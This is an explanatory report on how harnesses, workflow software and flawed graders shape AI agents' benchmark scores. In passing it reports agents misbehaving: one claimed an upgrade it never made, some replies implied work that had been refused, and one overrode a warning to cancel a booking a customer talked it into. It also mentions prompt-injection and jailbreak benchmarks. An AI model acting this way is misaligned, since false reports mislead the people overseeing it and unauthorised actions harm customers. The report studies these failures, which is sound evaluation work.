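The software's effect depends on what it does. Moving a model from one general-purpose harness to another usually changes its score by less than ten percentage points. Software that encodes the procedure's rules and blocks forbidden steps can have a much larger effect. In one experiment from September 2026, it raised an agent's success rate from 38% to 98%.

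### The same models in five harnesses

To separate the model's contribution to a benchmark score from the harness's, researchers have to run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced such a test in November, with twelve models and five harnesses. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) extended it to nineteen models in December.

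ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or checking freight charges. Most start with a short request and a folder of about 190 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion. Each combination of model and harness made 900 attempts. The table gives pass rates in per cent for the five best models and one of the weakest.

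| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22.0 | 23.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 10.4 |

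Eighteen models ran in all five harnesses. Within one harness, the best and worst models typically differed by 47.9 percentage points, while a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses typically differed by only 8.3. This comparison exaggerates the importance of the model, because the range of eighteen scores tends to be wider than the range of five. Among the five highest-scoring models, the typical difference was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. For a company choosing between leading models, the harness therefore mattered about as much as the model, at least on these tasks.

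The harness can also change which model scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Anthropic's Claude Code but lost to it by 4.7 points in OpenAI's Codex. No harness was best for every model, and the harnesses' averages were within 2.5 points of one another. Costs varied more. An attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, though its pass rates in the two were similar.

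ShellBench can't show why results differ between harnesses, because each harness has its own prompts, tools and way of running them. Technical problems may explain some of the gaps. In Pi and Claude Code, where Gemini 4 Carbon did worst, about 13% of its attempts failed every criterion, compared with at most 1.3% in the other three harnesses. Koc and colleagues treat such failures as a sign that the agent may have delivered nothing, but they can't tell whether the model, the harness or the servers caused them.

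These harnesses are general-purpose and let the model decide what to do next. The fuller harness in HandsOffBench had an effect of similar size, raising the best model's subtask score by seven points.

### Letting a program hold the order

A company can instead have a workflow engine control the order of steps. A workflow engine is a conventional program that records which steps have finished and starts a step only when its prerequisites are complete. Airflow and Temporal are widely used examples, and both are older than today's agents. For the payroll request, the engine could open the ticket, have a language model interpret the employee's reason, wait for the manager's approval and then grant the access. The model couldn't grant access too early because the engine would control that step.

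Many people already build automations that put ordinary software around a language model. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform on which users connect applications and language models in a diagram. In 41.8% of the templates, the model's output passed through ordinary program logic, such as a format check or an if-condition, before leading to an outside action such as sending an email. In another 26.5%, the output could lead to the action without such a step. Only 2.8% had a human approval step before the action. Public templates are often demonstrations, so companies' private workflows may have more safeguards.

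In one template for tracking invoices, a language model extracts the supplier and the amounts from the scanned text. Code then repairs the format, removes duplicates, compares the invoice with existing records and determines whether to update them or ask a person. These checks can't detect a misread amount that is still plausible.

A workflow engine can't handle a change that its developer didn't foresee, whereas an agent may be able to. A middle option is to let the agent run the conversation while a program tracks the state.

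### Four ways to give an agent the state

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested how much control the software around the model should have by changing only how the workflow state reached the agent, while keeping the model, rules and projects the same.

In their test, the agent manages a purchasing project. It gets a brief listing 5 to 18 steps with their prerequisites, and must do each step once unless the user explicitly orders it again. A scripted user then sends 44 messages, asking for steps out of order and, partway through, cancelling one step and changing some prerequisites. Every project includes two requests for steps that aren't ready, two mentions of finished work, a question about the cancelled step and one genuine order to redo a step.

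The researchers call their record of the work a task-state machine. It gives each step the first status in this list that applies:

1. **Cancelled**, if the user has cancelled it.
2. **Done**, if there is a valid receipt for it.
3. **Blocked**, if any of its prerequisites is not done.
4. **To do**, in all other cases.

The software also records which finished steps the user has ordered the agent to repeat. To carry out a step, the agent must write a receipt, which is a line containing the step's code and the work-order number from the user's current message. Nothing else counts as proof, so a step's status doesn't change if the agent merely says it has finished. This rule would have caught the Admin Panel agent, which reported an upgrade it had never made.

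An agent can make six kinds of error:

| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without an order to do so |
| Superseded | Carries out a cancelled step |
| Premature | Carries out a blocked step |
| Omission | Fails to carry out a requested step that is ready |
| Unrequested | Carries out a different step from the one requested |
| Refused redo | Refuses a genuine order to repeat a step |

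A project counts as a strict success only if the agent makes none of these errors in all 44 turns. The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Raw transcript:** the agent sees only the brief and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** every user message also comes with an accurate list of the steps and their statuses.
- **Directives:** a program works out which step the user means and adds an instruction, for example that the step is already done and the agent should not repeat it.
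- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the same instruction, and the program refuses to record any step that is cancelled, blocked, or done and not due for repetition.

The checklist came from the test's answer key. In the directives and enforcement conditions, the agent's model had to build the state machine from the brief, so it had no extra information. The table shows strict success for two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 128 projects per cell. "Reasoning" means the model reasoned at length before each reply.

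| Condition | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 10 steps | Qwen3-235B with reasoning, 15 steps | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 38% | 80% | 63% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 88% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 95% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Each increase in control helped when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the larger model did much better when given only the transcript, and the difference between directives and enforcement was small enough to be due to chance.

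The scores under enforcement measure very little of the model's own ability. A simple program that tried every step the user mentioned and kept no memory of what it had done scored 99% when the same software checked its actions.

### Why an accurate checklist was not enough

In one project, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery. Five messages later, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance, giving a new work-order number but not asking it to redo the work. Under the brief's rule, the agent should have confirmed that it already had the certificate. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B booked the insurance again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was already marked done, said it would proceed, and booked the insurance again. With a directive, it replied that the work was complete. Under enforcement, it also booked nothing new, so the software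 had no booking to block.

To find out why this happens, Zhang and colleagues returned to 248 such moments in the transcript condition, changed one thing at a time, and measured how often Qwen3-235B repeated the finished step.

| Change | Finished step repeated |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% |
| Directive placed in the system prompt instead | 9% |
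| The agent's own earlier receipt erased | 79% |

In 42 of the 52 repeats examined, the reply never mentioned that the step was already done. The agent checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether the step still needed doing.

The large effect of erasing the receipt suggests that the model relied mainly on its own earlier messages. In a related test, the agent kept its own status list, which nobody checked for accuracy. It succeeded in 70% of the ten-step projects, more than with the accurate checklist but fewer than with directives. When it repeated a step, its list nearly always had that step marked as done.

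Part of the checklist's poor result comes from the scoring. The main score counted a receipt line as a booking even when the agent cited it while declining to act. When the researchers excused those lines, success with the checklist rose from 55% to 79%, compared with 50% for the transcript, 90% for directives and 98% for enforcement. The four conditions kept the same order, but displaying the state looks much more useful under this scoring.

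A clear rule in the brief can also replace some of what the software does. Working from the transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded on 16 of 32 projects when the brief didn't say that each step should happen only once, and on all 32 when it did.

### When enforcement helps and when it does harm

Most of the errors that remained under enforcement were omissions, because the software could only refuse actions and couldn't make the agent act. Across ten sets of projects, Qwen3-235B missed 68 steps under enforcement. In 35 of them, the software had wrongly marked a ready step as blocked because the model had misread the brief or the later changes when it built the state machine.

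The software also has to identify which step the user means. In the main test, the requests used familiar wording and it almost never got this wrong. When another model reworded the requests, the software still identified about 98% of them correctly, but success fell from 100% to 78% under enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives. Most mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the software matched to a different equipment order. It then reported that the step was already done or blocked, and the agent acted accordingly. Agents that worked from the transcript or the checklist did no worse with the new wording.

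When the software refuses an action, the agent's reply can also mislead the user. In one set of projects with Qwen3.6-35B, the software refused 86 bookings, but in 70 cases the agent's reply still read as if it had done the work, because the agent received the refusal only on the next turn. The problem disappeared when the software returned the refusal immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply.

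Zhang and colleagues then tried the idea on two benchmarks they had not built. For the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a model turned the written policy into 16 rules, and a program checked each change against those rules and the database before allowing it. This raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Qwen3.6-35B's rate rose only from 73% to 75.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

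The two models made different mistakes. The rules would have caught a violation in 24% of the larger model's unguarded runs but only 3.5% of the smaller model's. The smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, mostly got the details of permitted changes wrong, such as the flight or payment method, and rules about who may change a booking can't detect those errors.

Weaker forms of control also helped Qwen3-235B on the airline tasks. It scored 52% when shown the relevant facts and rules, and 49% when given a warning that it could override by repeating the call. With 100 runs per condition, these results are too close to 54% to rank the methods. Letting the agent override warnings is risky, though. In one run, it overrode the warning and cancelled the booking "as a goodwill gesture" after the simulated customer said that a colleague had promised the cancellation.

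On PM-Bench, where the agent must notice when a postponed task falls due, enforcement worked less well than showing the agent a list of its pending tasks. The program used a language model to judge from a short written scene whether a task was due. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 with the list and 0.70 to 0.72 with directives or enforcement. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.72 with the list, 0.63 with no help, and 0.55 when the program enforced its own judgement. The program blocked about 22 of that agent's choices per run, and 17 of them were tasks that really were due. All of these runs used the same simulated week, so the exact scores matter less than the direction of the differences.

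Enforcement therefore helps when agents often break a rule and software can reliably detect violations. In the payroll request, a program can check that an approval is on record and has not expired, and that the employee's role is on the policy list. It should refuse the grant if any check fails. Deciding whether the employee's reason fits her job takes judgement. A program that refused every request it flagged as doubtful could block legitimate ones, so it would be better to show the agent the facts or send the case to a person.

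### Checking the result before work continues

A permitted action can still have an unwanted result. In World of Workflows, for example, automations lowered a user's security clearance after an ordinary equipment assignment. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project at the Harbin Institute of Technology, addresses this problem with EffectMatch, software that checks what an action changed before the next step can begin.

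Suppose a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right command and the database reports success, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction that it can still undo, collects all the changes and compares them with the approval. Let A be the approved changes and E the changes that occurred. The result is:

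- **exact**, if the software can account for every change and E = A;
- **diverged**, if it can account for every change and E ≠ A;
- **indeterminate**, if it can't be sure that it has seen every change.

The software lets dependent work continue only after an exact result. For the invoice, it undoes both changes and records the rejection, so that a later process doesn't treat the database's success message as a completed payment. It also ties each approval to the current records and allows it to be used only once. If the company blocks the supplier after approving the payment, the approval no longer works.

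The researchers tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks, having worked out the approved changes for each in advance. They planted errors such as missing writes, duplicate writes and altered values. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs that ended in a wrong state. It also accepted 27 runs in which a duplicate write had no effect on the records. A simpler safeguard, which undid a run whenever a tool reported an error, let through all nine harmful duplicates and blocked twelve of the harmless ones.

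These errors were artificial, and EffectMatch had no errors to catch in the test with live agents. Agents made 108 runs on six tasks, 54 of them with EffectMatch, and every run reached the approved state. EffectMatch at first failed to save the result in three of its runs, which the researchers fixed by changing how it handled the end of a run. The experiments therefore show that the comparison works, but not how many real mistakes it would prevent.

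A crash can also delay work that was done correctly. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the process after it had saved the right records but before it had logged its verdict. EffectMatch held back the next step every time because it had no confirmation that the work was complete. For payments this is safer than trying again, but a company would need staff or software to compare the records and release each held step.

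EffectMatch adds little delay, about a millisecond per task in one local test. Limited control over outside systems is a bigger obstacle. A company can hold a change to its own database until the check is complete, but it usually can't hold a payment made through another firm's service. In that case, EffectMatch can only inspect the result afterwards and stop further steps.

The method also needs someone to specify the approved changes before the agent acts. For a request to grant payroll access, these might be one new entry in the access list, with a given level and expiry date, and an update to the ticket. For a request to sort out a day's email, specifying the changes could take as much work as doing the task.

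## How far can the scores be trusted?

Benchmark scores can show large differences between agents, but they are unreliable for measuring small differences or predicting how an agent would do in a particular company. Some tasks have wrong answer keys, and both simulated users and model judges make mistakes. Agents that behave very differently can also get the same score.

### Faulty tasks and graders

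Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had grading that didn't always reflect whether the agent had done the task.

τ-bench was one of them. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that GPT-4o managed. In the shop setting it passed only 6%. An agent that printed the whole database did slightly better, with 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks check only whether the reply contains a certain piece of text.

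Some later models scored below the agent that did nothing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 public airline tasks, all run in the same general-purpose harness. GPT-5 passed 30% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 passed 16%. The harness may partly explain these low scores, since GPT-5 passed 60% of the airline tasks in Amadeus's regrading study.

Even a better score is hard to interpret without separate pass rates for the impossible tasks and the rest. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 tasks (54%). It could have passed all 19 impossible tasks and only 8 of the other 31 (26%), or none of the impossible tasks and 27 of the other 31 (87%).

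Other faults make agents fail when they have done nothing wrong. *SABER* (2025) found that the airline tasks contain contradictory booking policies, and that in some shop tasks the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" when several are on file. The paper includes a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Princeton University's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the other 24 have answer keys that break the airline's policy, and some require the agent to act on dates that have already passed.

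Sierra has since corrected the airline, shop and telephone tasks in τ³-bench, the 2026 version of the benchmark. Many of the corrections came from an Amazon audit and several from Anthropic. Scores from before and after these changes are not comparable, even though people often call all the versions "τ-bench".

Some benchmark faults have no agreed correction. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark for building data pipelines, fixed graders that rejected "true" where the answer key had 1, but deleted 30 columns of answers because experts couldn't agree on the right values. On average, any two experts agreed only 57.8% of the time.

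Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores 95%, and a gap between agents scoring 94% and 96% may reflect only how they handled the faulty tasks. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page already lists τ²-bench as saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its steps include running an automatic solution to prove that each task is solvable, investigating surprising results, and checking records that should not have changed. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Wan and colleagues took a similar precaution when they screened APIFlow-Bench for chains that no model could pass.

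### Simulated users

In one run of CRM-Agent-Bench, the simulated customer asked about the status of an order. Grok 4.6 asked for a PIN, although the task didn't require one. The simulated customer had no PIN in its instructions and made one up. The agent tried it 18 times, and the software rejected it every time. Meanwhile, the agent looked up the order and found that it had been delivered, but never told the customer, and the run timed out. Both the agent and the language model playing the customer contributed to this failure, but it would lower only the agent's score.

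Banerjee and colleagues ran six agents on all 555 tasks, three times with each of two models playing the user, to find out how much the choice of simulator matters. The table shows average strict success and how often the verdict on a task changed.

| Agent | User: GPT-6 Luna | User: Claude Haiku 5.5 | Verdict changed between simulators | Verdict changed between repeats with one simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
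| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.0% | 87.1% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | 84.3% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 83.8% | 10.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 82.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.6% | 83.2% | 12.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.6% | 78.6% | 13.5% | 9.6% |

Changing the simulator barely moved the average scores, and all the differences could be due to chance. Individual verdicts changed more often, but most of that change also occurred when the simulator stayed the same. The simulator had a larger effect on the amount of text that agents processed and produced, which changed by between −14% and +37%.

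This is reassuring about the choice between two language models to simulate customers, but both may differ from real customers in the same ways. Only comparisons with human conversations can show whether they do. Banerjee and colleagues mention two projects that make such comparisons, SimulatorArena (2025) and RealUserSim (2026), but did not compare their own simulators with people.

One remedy is to limit what the simulator can make up. τ²-bench (Barres et al.) ties the simulated customer's actions to the state of the phone, so the customer can do only what the phone allows. The customer can still misstate a fact that is not in the records.

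### Model judges

Banerjee and colleagues also compared their model judge with people. They selected 108 agent replies that the model had judged, deliberately including many failures, and had two of three human raters assess each one. The raters saw what the judge had seen, but not its verdict.

The two raters agreed on 96 of the 108 replies, and the judge matched them on 92 of those. It failed the other four, which both raters had passed, so it was slightly too strict in this sample. The raters disagreed on the remaining 12 replies, which left no agreed human answer to compare with the judge's. Because the raters saw no tool calls or records, the check covers whether a reply met the written criteria, not whether it was true.

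Judging whole traces is harder. Banerjee and colleagues, citing AgentRewardBench (2025), report that automatic evaluators of web agents' traces often disagree. Narrow questions appear to help. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 read full traces and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had used a search tool. Its answers matched human labels 94% to 99% of the time, though on only 20 tasks.

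### Unwilling, unable or never given the tool

An agent may avoid a forbidden action because it recognised that the action was forbidden, because it failed before reaching that point, or because it never had the tool needed to take the action. A score that counts only violations is the same in all three cases.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this problem in AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud. Its safety score is one minus the average share of each harmful task that the agent completed. An agent that tried every task but completed no part of any would get the same perfect score as one that refused them all.

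The table compares AgentHarm with two other safety benchmarks on the same 18 models, all from 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists instructions hidden in tool results, and R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe traces from unsafe ones. A score of 1 is the safest possible.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, safe traces recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
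| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising safe traces. A company could choose a model based on one of these scores and reject it based on another. The benchmarks test different things, so their results don't have to agree, but none of them measures safety in general.

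However, AgentHarm measures more than incompetence. Models that scored well on it also tended to refuse harmful requests disguised by "jailbreak" prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 after accounting for general knowledge. But general knowledge is an imperfect stand-in for skill with tools, so some models may still have scored well because they were weak agents.

The main score for R-Judge has a different flaw. It is F1, which combines precision and recall as HiL-Bench's score does. If a share π of the traces is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of π and a recall of 1, so

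F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the traces are unsafe, so a model that labels every trace unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe traces to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe traces and the accuracy on unsafe traces avoids this problem, because a model that always gives the same answer then scores 0.5.

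Wang and colleagues also nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample. Among seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), but this pattern disappeared with 18 models (a correlation of 0.02). Many studies of agents on procedures compare fewer than seven models, so patterns across their models deserve similar caution.

CRM-Agent-Bench helps separate the three explanations. Its standard agent has a router that gives the model only some of the tools on each turn. For the task in which a user asks to move another customer's appointment, Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that all sixteen systems had the forbidden tool when the user made the request, so the three that didn't try to use it could have done so.

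Such a check is not available for every task, and an agent may avoid prohibited behaviour partly because it does little. Nemotron Super 3 120B, which avoided prohibited behaviour most often, also made the fewest tool calls, about two per task. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning made the most, nearly eight, and tied for avoiding prohibited behaviour least often. Two systems are too few to prove a link.

### How closely the tests resemble real work

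Most of these benchmarks use invented records in small databases and simulated users who usually cooperate. Sierra tested more realistic conditions by turning its text conversations into phone calls with accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, but 26% to 38% with these difficulties added. Reasoning models working in text passed about 85%. Many calls went wrong early, when the agent misheard a name or email address and couldn't verify the customer.

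Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much better than others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. About 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for only 0.3%.

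A language model did the matching, and human checkers agreed with it about 90% of the time. The 43 benchmarks don't include τ-bench or either of the SOP benchmarks, so the exact shares don't apply to tests of procedures. The researchers suggest that benchmark makers favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to verify, and this probably holds for tests of procedures too. A program can check whether an agent issued a refund more easily than it can judge whether a manager's decision was wise.

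### Who writes the tests, and who has seen them

Many of the benchmark makers have a commercial interest in the results. Sierra and Salesforce sell customer-service agents, so they benefit from tests that suit their products. Scale AI and Surge AI sell training data, so they benefit from tests that models fail. The audits described here found many mistakes, but no evidence that a maker had skewed a test in its own favour.

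Corrections to a benchmark can bias its scores even when everyone is honest. A developer has good reason to report a task that its model failed unfairly, but less reason to look for tasks that its model passed unfairly. If most corrections come from developers, scores will tend to rise. Published tasks and traces let outsiders look for both kinds of mistake.

Publishing tasks also makes it easier for the answers to leak into training data or search results. Gritta and colleagues saw agents find partial answers to GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, directly on the web. For comparison, they wrote five new questions. GPT-4.1 answered four of them correctly, and 8 of 15 GAIA questions. Leakage therefore had no visible benefit, but the sample is far too small to rule one out. The StepBench comparison with new wikiHow articles is better evidence that familiarity may raise scores.

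Some makers restrict access instead. Users of *GAIA-Verified*, a corrected version of part of GAIA, must agree not to repost the tasks where web crawlers can collect them. This may slow leakage, but it makes the tasks harder for outsiders to inspect.

Scores can also rise without any leak if a developer trains on similar tasks. In *Data your model hasn't seen*, the data company Toloka reports that training on 1,540 business tasks raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on τ³-bench's shop tasks by 8.9 points, to 86.8%. After training, the model consulted the knowledge base before its first change in 81.5% of a separate set of tasks, up from 49.6%. That behavior is useful, but the τ³-bench score may still overstate how well the model would handle less familiar work.

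### Reading a reported score

If a vendor advertises that its agent passes 83% of τ-bench's airline tasks, a reader should first ask which version of the benchmark it used and what an agent that did nothing would have scored on that version.

The number of tasks determines how precise the figure is. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work, the margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

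where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. With Princeton's 26 airline tasks, 83% has a margin of about 14 percentage points. With the 555 tasks of CRM-Agent-Bench, the margin would be about 3 points. Running the same 26 tasks more often doesn't make them more representative, though it does show whether the agent is consistent. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 tasks had a different result the second time.

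Readers should also check which harness, simulated user and judge were used, how a pass was determined, and who ran the test. Results on tasks similar to their own are more useful than the overall average. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.5% of CRM-Agent-Bench's payment tasks but only 63.2% of its customer-support tasks. A company can learn even more by running the agent on a sample of its own past cases, including some where the right action was to refuse or to ask a person.
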